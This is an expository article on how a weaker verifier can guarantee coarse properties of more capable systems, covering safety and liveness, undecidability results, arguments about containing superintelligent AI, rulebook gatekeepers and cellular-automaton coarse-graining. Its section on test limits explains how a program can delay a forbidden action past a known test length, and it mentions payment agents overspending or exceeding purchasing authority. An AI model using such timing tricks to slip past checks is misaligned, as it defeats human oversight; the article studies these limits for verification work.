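# Guaranteeing coarse properties of systems more complex than their verifier

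## What does it mean to guarantee a coarse property of a system one cannot fully follow?

Verifying a system means establishing that it meets a stated requirement. Textbook examples, such as a circuit or a sorting routine, tend to be small enough to read from end to end. But people also have to vouch for systems that they cannot simulate and whose next step they cannot predict. Some statements about such systems can still be certain, and physicists, control engineers and computer scientists have each found ways to prove them. Interest in those methods has grown now that people must oversee AI systems whose work they cannot fully follow.

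An engineer seals two kilograms of nitrogen in a rigid 50-litre tank. No computer could track the roughly 4 × 10²⁵ molecules inside, but the engineer doesn't need to track them, because the pressure depends almost entirely on the amount of gas, the volume and the temperature. If the temperature stays below 330 kelvin (57 °C), the pressure stays below about 40 bar, so a tank built for 60 bar is strong enough.

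Suppose a company lets a software agent make payments and wants to know that the agent will never spend more than 10,000 dollars. Ramp, Mercury, Corpay and Sunrate already give AI agents corporate cards to pay vendors, book travel and buy supplies, according to *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026), an article on the payments news site PYMNTS. Umoh reports in *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?* that the card network Mastercard is preparing for agents that overspend. Nobody at the company using the agent can predict which supplier it will pick or what it will pay, but the company can still limit the total.

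### The parts of a guarantee

The *target system* is the system about which someone wants a guarantee, such as the gas in its tank or the payment agent. The *verifier* is the person, program or AI system that has to establish the property. The *specification* is the exact statement of that property. The guarantee also depends on assumptions about everything outside the target system, which make up the *environment model*.

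*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes a typical verification tool, which takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and checks whether the system satisfies the property in that environment. If it doesn't, the tool usually supplies a counterexample, which is a run of the system that breaks the property. If it does, some tools supply a proof or certificate.

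The environment model is easy to overlook because much of it seems too obvious to write down. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) gives the example of device-driver code, where the environment might be a model of the operating system. For the tank, the environment model includes the assumptions that the temperature stays below 330 kelvin and that nobody pumps in more gas. For the agent, it might include the assumption that the agent has one card and no other way to pay.

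A *coarse property* depends on only a few large-scale features of a system's behaviour. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if every run it can produce is in the set. Suppose a function $f$ maps each detailed state to the few quantities that matter. The property is coarse if any two runs with the same sequence of $f$-values are either both in the set or both outside it. For the payment agent, $f(s)$ is the total paid so far, and the specification is that $f(s) \le 10{,}000$ in every state. If one agent buys staplers and another buys server time, for the same sums in the same order, then either both meet the specification or both violate it.

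Coarse properties are often easier to specify as well as easier to prove. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can write an exact specification for the part of a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects. A minimum distance between the moving car and any object is straightforward to specify, and the specification need not mention the learned components. But a coarse property also ignores things that somebody cares about, such as whether anyone wanted what an agent bought. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out that an agent can stay within a card's spending limit and still exceed its purchasing authority.

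### "Never" and "eventually"

Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977) separated two types of property that need different kinds of proof. A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, such as an agent spending more than 10,000 dollars. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, such as the agent paying every invoice.

Alpern and Schneider made the distinction exact. Write $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ states of a run $\sigma$, $\alpha$ for any finite beginning of a run, and $\beta$ for any continuation. Then a property $P$ is

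$$\text{a safety property if}\quad \forall \sigma \notin P\;\; \exists i\;\; \forall \beta:\;\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P,$$

$$\text{a liveness property if}\quad \forall \alpha\;\; \exists \beta:\;\; \alpha\beta \in P.$$

Every run that breaks a safety property does so at some identifiable point, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. The payment record up to the purchase that broke the property is enough to prove the violation. No finite record can prove that the agent broke a liveness property, because the missing payment might still come later. With a deadline, the requirement becomes a safety property. For example, an agent has violated "pays every invoice within 30 days" if an invoice is still unpaid on day 31.

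Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The company wants both, since an agent that never does anything stays within any budget but gets no work done. Writers on AI often use "safety" more loosely. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the most important requirements of correct behaviour, whatever their logical form.

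A verification method is *sound* if it never confirms a property that a system lacks, and *complete* if it confirms the property for every system that has it. If the property is staying within budget, an auditor who approves only agents with no access to money is sound, and one who approves every agent is complete, but neither is useful. Unsoundness is the more serious failing because an unsound method guarantees nothing, while an incomplete one rejects some systems that would have behaved well. Every sound method that has to judge arbitrary programs rejects some safe ones. Pérez-Acle (2026) proves in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that no sound rulebook with mechanically checkable evidence covers every program that never performs a forbidden action.

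### Four senses of "weaker"

The engineer cannot simulate the gas as fast as it evolves, and so is short of *computing time*. Pérez-Acle considers programs judged only on their first $T$ steps. Every such property is decidable, because the verifier can run the program for $T$ steps and look. But there is a theorem that any verifier that always answers correctly must take close to $T$ steps on some program, though shortcuts may exist for others.

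A verifier may also have less memory, or a shorter description, than the system it checks. Pérez-Acle shows that any sound rulebook $n$ bits long leaves out some permitted program of about $n$ bits. In a related result, *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that above some threshold of complexity, no fixed formal system can certify all valid behaviours, where a behaviour's complexity is the length of its shortest description.

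Having less *knowledge* than the system is a different limitation. The company might own a far larger computer than the one the agent runs on and still not know what a supplier told the agent in an email. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) describes organisations in which software makes security decisions that no one present fully understands, and regards this partial understanding as permanent.

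In the last sense, the verifier has less *skill at strategy* than the system. Dalrymple and colleagues remark that one should expect a grandmaster to beat a novice. They raise a similar worry about testing, where an adversary may be better than the testers at finding the inputs that cause harm.

These shortages often occur together, but a result about one does not automatically hold for another. A chess novice can see the whole board and knows all the rules, so the novice does not lack information. A poker player with unlimited computing power still cannot see the other hands. The gatekeeper in Pérez-Acle's main theorem knows the rule, can read the program's code and has no time limit. More information would not help it, so Pérez-Acle calls the obstruction "computational, not informational".

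A verifier with little computing time can sometimes check a proof that it could never have found. This does much to make up for the lack of time, but it doesn't supply missing facts. Kang and Kim (2026) argue in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that a program can determine whether a proof is correct, but no derivation from axioms and mathematical definitions alone can determine whether an estimated probability matches the true one, because the true probability depends on facts about the world.

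### Predicting a move and bounding an outcome

A verifier who cannot predict what a system will do can still have good reason to be certain about where it will end up. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue could play as well as it did by making the predicted moves, so a weaker player cannot predict them all. Yet its programmers knew that it would try to win, and they could foresee the results of its moves better than the moves themselves. The article is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about the difficulty of portraying minds greater than one's own.

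The article describes a thought experiment in which you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and a second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. On every turn, you assign the same probabilities to both machines' moves, but you would still expect to lose to Deep Blue and think you had a good chance of beating RandomBlue. So a reasoner who cannot calculate everything does not get its beliefs about the outcome just by combining its beliefs about the moves.

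"Deep Blue will probably win" is still a forecast, though, and it depends on Deep Blue's goals and ability. If the game takes place on a board program that rejects illegal moves, a novice who cannot predict a single move of a chess master can still be certain that every move played will be legal. That certainty rests entirely on the board program, which is simple enough for the novice to check, so it holds whatever the master's character or ability. Pressure-relief valves work the same way, and Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, cite them as a precedent for containing AI agents, because a valve discharges at its threshold whatever caused the pressure to rise. A payment service that declines any charge that brings the total above $10,000 would give the company the same kind of guarantee.

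Legality is a modest guarantee, since the novice will still lose. Whether a weaker player can guarantee something it cares about more depends on the game. In noughts and crosses, a child who has memorised the right replies can guarantee at least a draw against any opponent. *Vingean uncertainty* allows for this exception, because the best play in a very simple and closed domain may already be known, so a superior mind cannot surprise anyone. Chess is too large for a novice to do the same.

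### Three grades of guarantee

The strongest guarantee is a proof that covers all of a system's behaviours. Suppose a program's only payment instruction sits in a loop that runs at most 100 times and pays 50 dollars each time. Then the program spends at most 5,000 dollars on any input. This bound follows mathematically from the code alone, but it holds for real payments only if the hardware executes the code as written and the bank doesn't process a payment twice.

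Guarantees about deployed systems are therefore at best of the next grade, a proof that covers all behaviours under stated assumptions. Moon and Varshney, for example, treat the AI as a procedure that might return any action, and prove that the software around it emits only events that a fixed policy permits. They call the guarantee universal, and it covers every sequence of actions that an AI could send through that software. But it assumes that the AI has no other way to affect the outside world, and the theorem does not cover bugs in the operating system or the hardware.

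Dalrymple and colleagues show how to quantify the effect of a doubtful assumption on a guarantee. If the model of the world is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, then a property proved within the model holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Over 1,000 steps, the same valid proof guarantees the property with probability at least 99.9 percent if the error rate is one in a million, but only about 37 percent if it is one in a thousand.

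The remaining grade of guarantee is a bound on probability with a stated confidence, though people tend to leave out the confidence. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing intervention, from which one may conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. If failures are independent, the confidence in that conclusion is only about 63 percent, because a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37 percent chance of a clean record over that distance. The conclusion also holds only while conditions stay the same, and human drivers might grow more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them.

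A record of passed tests does not reach even this grade until someone states how the tests were chosen and what the results imply. It also cannot establish that something never happens. As Kang and Kim put it, a claim about all cases needs a proof, and no finite list of checked cases can replace one. In practice, a guarantee can mix grades. The engineer calculating the figure for the tank assumes a maximum temperature and also ignores the extremely improbable case in which far more molecules than usual strike one wall at the same moment. Although a proof is a higher grade than a statistical bound, a proof that depends on a doubtful assumption can be worth less than a sound bound.

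With the tank, the board program and the spending limit, a weak verifier can be sure of something about a system it could never follow step by step. These are favourable cases, since gas molecules do not look for weak points in the tank and a chess master has no reason to tamper with the board. When can a verifier that lacks time, memory, knowledge or strategic skill prove a coarse property of a stronger system? What must it assume? Does the guarantee still hold when the system is an AI more capable than its human overseers?

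## What do the impossibility theorems rule out?

Several theorems about computation seem to imply that the answer to these questions is "never", and writers on AI often cite them that way. The oldest is Alan Turing's 1936 theorem on the *halting problem*, which states that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever.

The proof assumes that such a program, $D$, exists and derives a contradiction. We number all programs and write a new program $G$ that takes a number $n$ and uses $D$ to predict whether program $n$ stops when its input is $n$. $G$ runs for ever if $D$ predicts that program $n$ stops, and stops if $D$ predicts that program $n$ runs for ever. $G$ has a number too, and when it receives that number as input, it does the opposite of what $D$ predicts, so $D$ is wrong about $G$.

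A verifier can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, but no procedure can confirm, for every program that never stops, that it never stops. If such a procedure existed, a verifier could run it alongside the program and always learn whether the program stops, which the halting theorem rules out.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a generalisation. If a property concerns what programs do, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. A verifier can easily check, for example, whether a program has fewer than 100 lines or contains a payment instruction.

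No verifier can decide, for every program, whether it will stay within a budget like the payment agent's. For any computation, we can write a program that runs it and then pays a supplier 20,000 dollars. That program stays within a budget of 10,000 dollars exactly if the computation never stops, so a verifier that could judge every program's spending could also solve the halting problem. A property can therefore be undecidable even when it is as coarse as a limit on a single running total.

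### Two arguments that advanced AI cannot be verified

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues use the same construction, with harm to people in place of overspending, to argue that a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, cannot be contained. Their program runs an arbitrary computation and then executes an instruction that harms humans, so it is harmful if and only if the computation stops. They also assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program that a general-purpose computer can run, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no algorithm can determine whether such a machine will do harm. They reject the usual workaround of verifying only restricted kinds of program because they think a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not work under those restrictions.

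The theorem is correct, but it covers less than the paper's title suggests. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some control strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. A strategy that sometimes blocks harmless actions does not count, though a cautious operator might accept one. They also conclude that people will at best have to accept a small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. A sound verifier avoids the dangerous error, which is approving a harmful program, by refusing every program it cannot prove harmless.

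Their proof also requires an arbitrary computation to be harmless until it stops. They justify this by pointing out that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is isolated from the external world. So any computation is certain to be harmless if it has no means of acting on anything. The harm depends on access to the harmful instruction, and a verifier may be able to check that access without understanding the computation.

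In a preprint with the same title, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) grant that people run billions of programs without formal safety guarantees and trust them for practical purposes. They doubt that a superintelligence would deserve the same trust.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the argument to systems that rewrite their own code. For a broad class of fixed procedures that turn each version of a system into the next, no algorithm can determine for every starting version whether the update will preserve its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of preserving that status. Gumbau Mezquita infers that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate. The paper also argues that supervision by a second AI would not help, because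 an adequate supervisor would itself be a general, self-modifying system that needed its own supervisor.

The inference is too strong, because a property can be proved to hold across updates that change the function a system computes. Suppose a payment agent adds one supplier to its list at every update and leaves its spending check unchanged. It computes a different function after each update, yet there is a short proof that no version overspends, because the first version contains the check and every update preserves it.

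Gumbau Mezquita also proves that for every "bounded verification scheme" that approves every system whose observed behaviour is correct, some evolving system passes every check while violating the requirement at every stage. By definition, these schemes only observe behaviour on finitely many inputs, so the result does not cover a verifier that reads the code. Such a verifier can prove that a loop that makes at most 100 payments of 50 dollars stays within budget on infinitely many inputs, without trying any of them.

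### What evidence can confirm

In Pérez-Acle's setting, an AI assistant submits programs, and a gatekeeper must judge them from their code. One rulebook covers permitted programs and another covers forbidden ones. A rulebook covers a program if there is a certificate that a mechanical check accepts in finite time, although the search for that certificate may take forever. Pérez-Acle asks whether each rulebook can be complete, which is a finer question than whether the property is decidable, because one rulebook can be complete when the other cannot.

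Pérez-Acle applies this to three requirements. Prohibition means that the program never performs a certain action. Confidentiality means that whatever it publishes is the same for both values of a secret bit. Response means that it eventually answers every request.

| Requirement | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Yes | No |
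| Confidentiality | No | No |
| Response | No | No |

When a program violates a prohibition, the certificate is the number of steps after which the violation occurs, and the gatekeeper checks it by running the program for that many steps. Compliance is different because a rulebook that covered every compliant program could also be used to confirm that a computation never stops, whenever that is true.

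For confidentiality, consider a program that runs some computation and then publishes the secret bit. It complies if and only if the computation never stops, so evidence cannot confirm every case of compliance. Evidence cannot confirm every leak either. Suppose a second program publishes a 0 immediately if the secret bit is 0, but if the bit is 1, it runs the computation first and publishes a 0 only when that has finished. If the computation stops, the output is the same for both bits, so nothing leaks (the observer in this model sees no timing). If it never stops, the output stays empty when the bit is 1, which reveals the secret. To confirm this leak, the gatekeeper would have to confirm that the computation never stops.

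The same trick works for response. A program that finishes a computation before answering any request will leave every request unanswered if and only if the computation never stops. To show that compliance is no easier to confirm, Pérez-Acle uses a program that runs the computation for $n$ steps on request number $n$. The program answers if the computation has not stopped by then and otherwise stays silent, so it answers every request if and only if the computation never stops.

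All of these results follow from a general theorem about requirements on visible behaviour. Evidence can confirm membership in a category of programs exactly when, for every member, some finite record of behaviour settles its membership whatever the program does later, and a machine can list the records that count. If a requirement permits some programs and forbids others, evidence can never fully confirm membership in whichever group contains the programs that never do anything visible, because a program that has done nothing so far may still act.

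The practical rule Pérez-Acle draws from the theorem is to demand something the program visibly does, such as publishing a signed attestation before acting. Such a requirement covers nothing the program does afterwards, so it cannot replace a lasting prohibition like a spending limit.

A program can be short and easy to understand but still hard to certify. One of Pérez-Acle's examples checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, unproved when Pérez-Acle wrote, is that no such number exists, so certifying the program amounts to proving the conjecture.

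### The program that does the opposite

Pérez-Acle's limits on a verifier's length, time and memory all depend on a program that runs the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict. Such a program can be written because the logician Stephen Kleene proved that any general-purpose programming language allows a program to work with its own code.

To see the limit on length, suppose a sound rulebook has a checking procedure $n$ bits long. Let $q$ be a program that searches all possible certificates for one by which the rulebook permits $q$, and performs the forbidden action if and only if it finds one. If the rulebook permitted $q$, then $q$ would find the certificate and perform the forbidden action, so the rulebook would not be sound. A sound rulebook therefore never permits $q$, even though $q$ is harmless because its search never ends.

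Apart from the checking procedure, $q$ contains only a fixed amount of code, so its length is $n$ bits plus a constant. Pérez-Acle built $q$ for four simple rulebooks of 64 to 409 characters, and the fixed part was 938 to 949 characters long. The length of $q$ is therefore close to $n$ bits only for long rulebooks.

For anyone who trusts that the rulebook is sound, this argument proves that $q$ is harmless, so $q$ can be verified even though the rulebook misses it. They can add $q$ to the rulebook as a special case, but every sound rulebook misses some program, so the longer one will miss another.

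With a time limit of $T$ steps, running the program settles the question. To show that no always-correct verifier can do much better on every program, Pérez-Acle constructs a program $d_T$ that runs the verifier on $d_T$ itself. If the verdict is "permitted", $d_T$ performs the forbidden action, and if the verdict is "forbidden", it does nothing. Any verdict that arrives early enough for $d_T$ to act on it is therefore wrong. An always-correct verifier must take so long that $d_T$ runs out of time, which requires a number of steps proportional to $T$ on computers that can simulate one another efficiently. Yet $d_T$ is short, because writing down the limit takes only about $\log_2 T$ bits, or 40 bits for a trillion steps.

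Pérez-Acle tested eight verifiers against programs built to defeat them in this way, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. At every limit, the verifier that simulated the whole run was right and the other seven were wrong, including one that simulated half the run and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction.

Real computers have finite memory, which makes questions about them decidable in principle. A program with $m$ bits of memory has at most $2^m$ states, so if it has not misbehaved within $2^m$ steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat the same states forever without misbehaving. But $2^m$ is more than $10^{30}$ for $m = 100$, and an always-correct verifier needs a number of steps proportional to $2^m$ in the worst case.

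Such a verifier also needs nearly as much memory as the programs it judges. If it used much less than $m$ bits, a program with $m$ bits would have room to run the verifier on itself and contradict the verdict. The exact bound is $m$ minus an amount proportional to the length of the verifier's code. Of the theorems in this area, this one bears most directly on weak verifiers. A verifier with much less memory cannot correctly judge every program that uses $m$ bits, but it can still be sound if it is allowed to refuse some safe programs.

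Randomness does not help either. If a verifier that flips coins gave the right answer with probability at least 2/3 on every program, one could compute the probability of each verdict and pick the more likely one. That would give a verifier that is always right, which is impossible. The small error rate that Alfonseca and colleagues hope for can therefore only be an average over many programs, not a guarantee for each one.

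### What a gatekeeper can still do

These limits apply to a gatekeeper that must give a correct verdict on every program, which is more than most gatekeepers need to do. Let $P$ be the set of permitted programs and $O$ the set of programs that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. Pérez-Acle shows that the gatekeeper can do its job whenever there is a set $A$ whose membership it can check and which satisfies

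$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P.$$

The set $A$ contains every program that the gatekeeper must admit and none that it must refuse. It doesn't matter which other harmless programs $A$ contains.

Suppose the company's agent only needs to submit payment programs in a fixed form that states the number of payments and the amount of each. The verifier multiplies the two numbers and admits the program if the result is at most 10,000 dollars. It rejects countless harmless programs written in other ways, but none that the company needs. Some operating systems contain verifiers that work on the same principle, admitting only extensions they can prove safe. The approach fails if the company insists on admitting every harmless program, because $A$ would then have to equal $P$, and nobody can check membership of $P$.

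A crude choice of $A$ can exclude many permitted systems. Pérez-Acle examined every system in a simple class with three, four or five states. The easiest safe rule is to admit only systems that contain no forbidden action anywhere, even in a part that never runs. This rule admitted 71.9 percent of the permitted systems with three states, but only 47.3 percent of those with five.

Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions and ran them for limited numbers of steps to measure how often short tests miss unsafe behavior in ordinary programs. Only 1.6 percent of the programs were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30.2 percent of the unsafe ones and a 16-step test missed 2.9 percent. Tests of 128 steps or more missed none, regardless of program length. These figures exclude programs that Pérez-Acle could not classify, which could include some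 with very late violations.

The confidentiality test wrongly rejected some compliant programs, at most 0.37 percent, at every test length from 64 steps up. Pérez-Acle traced the errors that remained in long tests to programs that publish the same endless sequence for both values of the secret but at different speeds, so one output is always ahead of the other when the test stops.

Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical". Random programs seldom delay their violations, but anyone can delay one deliberately with a counter. One of Pérez-Acle's templates counts down from a chosen number $d$ and performs the forbidden action at step $2d + 3$, so anyone who knows the length of the test can choose $d$ so that the violation comes after the test ends. A 128-step test is therefore good evidence about randomly generated programs but almost no evidence about programs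 whose author has studied the test. Pérez-Acle acknowledges that the simulations do not estimate how deployed AI agents behave.

### Must the verifier match the system's complexity?

Gregory Chaitin's 1974 incompleteness theorem limits what a formal theory can prove about the complexity of strings of symbols, though it can seem to imply that a small verifier cannot prove anything about a very complex system. Chaitin measured a string's complexity by the length of the shortest program that prints it. For every sound formal theory there is a bound, set by the theory's size, such that the theory cannot prove of any particular string that its complexity exceeds the bound, even though all but finitely many strings do exceed it.

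*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) gives the proof. It uses a program that searches through all of the theory's proofs until it finds one showing that some string has complexity greater than $n$, and then prints that string. The program consists of a fixed part of $c$ bits, which includes the proof checker, and about $\log_2 n$ bits to write down $n$. Once $n$ is larger than $c + \log_2 n$, the program is shorter than $n$ bits, so it cannot print a string of complexity greater than $n$. The search must therefore fail, and the theory contains no such proof. If the fixed part is 10,000 bits long, the theory cannot prove that any string has complexity greater than about 10,015 bits.

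Vassilev applies this to guardrails, the filters that block harmful requests to language models, and concludes that any set of guardrails will miss some harmful requests. But the unprovable statement in the proof is that a request has high complexity, not that it is harmful. A filter can block a request without proving that its complexity is high, and a filter that blocks every request lets no harmful ones through.

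Chaitin's theorem does not rule out proofs of simple facts about complex objects. Suppose a payment agent chooses its suppliers using a table of a billion random digits, and its only payment instruction blocks any payment that would bring its total spending above 10,000 dollars. A small theory cannot prove that the table is as complex as it is, but it can easily prove that the agent stays within budget, because that proof does not depend on what the table contains.

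A related argument comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), W. Ross Ashby stated the law of requisite variety, which people sometimes cite to show that a regulator must be as complex as whatever it regulates. Suppose that one of $|D|$ possible disturbances occurs and the regulator picks one of $|R|$ responses. If different disturbances always lead to different outcomes when the response is the same, then

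$$\text{number of possible outcomes} \;\ge\; \frac{|D|}{|R|}.$$

With 100 disturbances and 10 responses, the regulator cannot reduce the number of outcomes below 10.

Now suppose an agent can choose among a million different purchases, while the payment service can only approve or decline. The formula's condition does not hold here, because every declined purchase leaves the account unchanged, so its minimum of 500,000 outcomes does not apply. The company also wants to control only whether the total stays within the limit. The only difference between purchases that matters for this is whether they fit into the remaining budget, so two responses are enough. If the agent had fifty routes to the company's money and each needed a different countermeasure, two responses would not be enough. Ashby's law is therefore a reason to reduce the number of routes, but it doesn't require the payment service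 to be as complex as the agent.

### Systems built to halt

Engineers can also choose what kind of system to build. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept Rice's theorem and argue that AI systems should have guarantees built into their design. A neural network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed amount of computation, so it always stops. If its input has $L$ bits, a verifier could in principle try all $2^L$ inputs and check every output. For 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, there are about $10^{301}$ inputs. Melo and colleagues call such a problem decidable but intractable.

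Designers have two easier options. They can start from a few components with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties, which yields infinitely many verified systems without needing a test that works on arbitrary systems. Or they can check each output as the system runs and replace any unacceptable one with a harmless default.

A language model that produces one answer always stops if the answer's length is capped, but an agent that calls the model repeatedly until a task is done may never stop. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of rounds.

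A guarantee that a system halts does not make its other properties decidable, although they write that it does. Pérez-Acle gives a counterexample. On input $n$, a program runs a given computation for $n$ steps and outputs 1 if the computation has stopped by then and 0 if it has not. The program halts on every input, but it always outputs 0 if and only if the computation never stops. To try every case, a verifier therefore needs a limit on the inputs as well as a guarantee of halting. The neural network with an $L$-bit input has both.

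Gumbau Mezquita objects that the guarantee would have to cover whatever finite configuration a self-modifying system turns into next. In 1950 Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list all the statements of first-order logic that hold in every finite structure, so there is no general method for proving that a property holds in all finite configurations. But a program that rewrites itself on one computer with $m$ bits of memory can only reach that computer's $2^m$ states, so a single finite check covers all its later versions. The objection applies to a system that can keep acquiring more memory. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that any single finite system is decidable but adds that the check may still take far too much computation, as Pérez-Acle's time bound also implies.

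### "Every program" and "this program"

The pessimistic arguments share a logical error. The theorems show that every method of verification fails on some program. The pessimists conclude that some program, such as an advanced AI system, defeats every method. Write $V$ for a method and $p$ for a program:

$$\forall V\;\exists p:\; V \text{ fails on } p \qquad \text{does not imply} \qquad \exists p\;\forall V:\; V \text{ fails on } p.$$

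*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, draws an analogy with mathematics. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. In the same way, engineers routinely work out some of the consequences of running a particular program.

Alfonseca and colleagues try to close this gap by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program. CSER replies that engineers could design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. That reply is less convincing now that AI agents write and run code as part of their work. But the logical point does not depend on that reply, because a machine that runs arbitrary code still cannot overspend if it has no access to the company's money.

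In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) cites many of these limits and concludes that no one can reliably guarantee a complex AI system's behaviour in open-ended use. But even he grants that worst-case results do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify. Conversely, CSER warns that a program that is predictable in principle may be too complex to predict in practice and may have consequences that nobody intended.

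## When does a complicated system follow simple rules at a larger scale?

One way to prove something about a particular complicated system is to find large-scale features that follow a simple rule of their own. The verifier can then use that rule and ignore everything else. Physicists do this routinely and call it *coarse-graining*, but they often rely on approximations whose error nobody has bounded. A guarantee needs a large-scale rule that is exact or has a known error bound.

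### Running and summarising in either order

Let $F$ be the rule that takes the detailed system one step forward, and let $f$ again be the function that reduces a detailed state $s$ to the few quantities that matter. A coarse rule $G$ is exact if there is a number of steps $T$ such that

$$f(F^{T}(s)) = G(f(s)) \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

The left-hand side runs the detailed system for $T$ steps and then summarises the result. The right-hand side summarises the starting state and then applies the coarse rule once. The equation is called the *commutation condition* because summarising and advancing the system can be done in either order. Applying it $t$ times gives $f(F^{Tt}(s)) = G^{t}(f(s))$, so the coarse rule stays correct for as long as the system runs.

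A suitable $G$ exists exactly when any two states that share a summary now also share one $T$ steps later. For example, suppose a digital clock shows minutes and seconds, and the summary is the minute. No coarse rule works for $T = 1$, because 10:00 and 10:59 have the same summary but different ones a second later. A rule does exist for $T = 60$, because the minute goes up by one whatever the seconds were.

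### Predicting a cellular automaton without running it

A *cellular automaton* is a grid of cells that all update at once by the same local rule. In the simplest kind, the cells form a row, each holds a 0 or a 1, and a cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are $2^8 = 256$ of these "elementary" rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255. Some rules soon produce a fixed or repeating pattern, while others produce patterns that look random. Rule 110 is a universal computer, meaning it can carry out any computation given the right starting row.

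Wolfram called a system *computationally irreducible* if the only way to learn its state after a million steps is to compute about a million steps. He suggested that such systems are common in nature and that this is why complex systems are hard to predict. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, examines several ways to make the definition precise and concludes that irreducibility, so defined, rules out only predictions for all cases at once, over infinite time or with infinite precision. A verifier of a coarse property seldom needs such predictions.

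The best evidence for this is the systematic search by Israeli and Goldenfeld in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. They divided the row into blocks of $N$ cells, called "supercells", and worked out how a block changes over $N$ steps. Influence travels at most one cell per step, so the result depends only on the block and its two neighbours. They then looked for a projection that met the commutation condition. A projection replaces the $2^N$ possible contents of a block with fewer values.

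*Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (Israeli and Goldenfeld, 2005) describes two search strategies. The first is to try every projection onto two values, of which there are 254 for blocks of three cells and 65,534 for blocks of four. The second is to merge two block contents and then keep merging whatever the condition requires. An attempt fails if everything merges into a single value.

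Israeli and Goldenfeld found exact coarse rules for 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules. The 16 for which they found none were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the versions of these with left and right exchanged, 0 and 1 exchanged, or both. They suspected that the obstacle was limited computing power, but did not know whether it was something deeper.

To check a proposed projection for blocks of three, a computer only has to go through the $2^9 = 512$ possible contents of three neighbouring blocks. If the projection passes, it holds for rows of any length, even infinite ones, for all time.

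### From rule 146 to rule 128

Rule 146 turns a cell into a 1 if the cell and its neighbours are 111, 100 or 001, and into a 0 otherwise. Its patterns look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in threes and represented each block as 1 if it was 111 and as 0 otherwise. The blocks follow rule 128, under which a cell becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1. Rule 128 is easy to predict because every run of 1s loses a cell at each end at every step until none are left.

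Here is the calculation for a row of 15 cells whose ends join to form a ring:

| Step of rule 146 | Cells | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 010 111 111 111 001 | 0 1 1 1 0 |
| 1 | 000 011 111 110 110 | |
| 2 | 000 101 111 100 001 | |
| 3 | 101 000 111 010 010 | 0 0 1 0 0 |

One step of rule 128 also turns 01110 into 00100, so both routes lead to the same summary.

They always do, because rule 146 produces three 1s in a row only from five 1s in a row. If the first of the three came from 001, the pattern one cell further along would start with 01, and rule 146 turns both 010 and 011 into 0. If it came from 100, the next pattern would have to be 001, and the one after that would start with 01. So the first 1 came from 111, and since 110 gives 0, the cells to the right must have been 1s too. By the same argument, five 1s come only from seven, and seven only from nine. A block is therefore 111 after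 three steps only if it and both its neighbours were 111 at the start, which is what rule 128 requires.

This gives a guarantee about a system that looks random. A run of 99 full blocks with other blocks on both sides will be gone after 50 steps of rule 128, which correspond to 150 steps of rule 146, whatever the other cells contain, so the verifier doesn't have to predict them.

### Irrelevant and relevant detail

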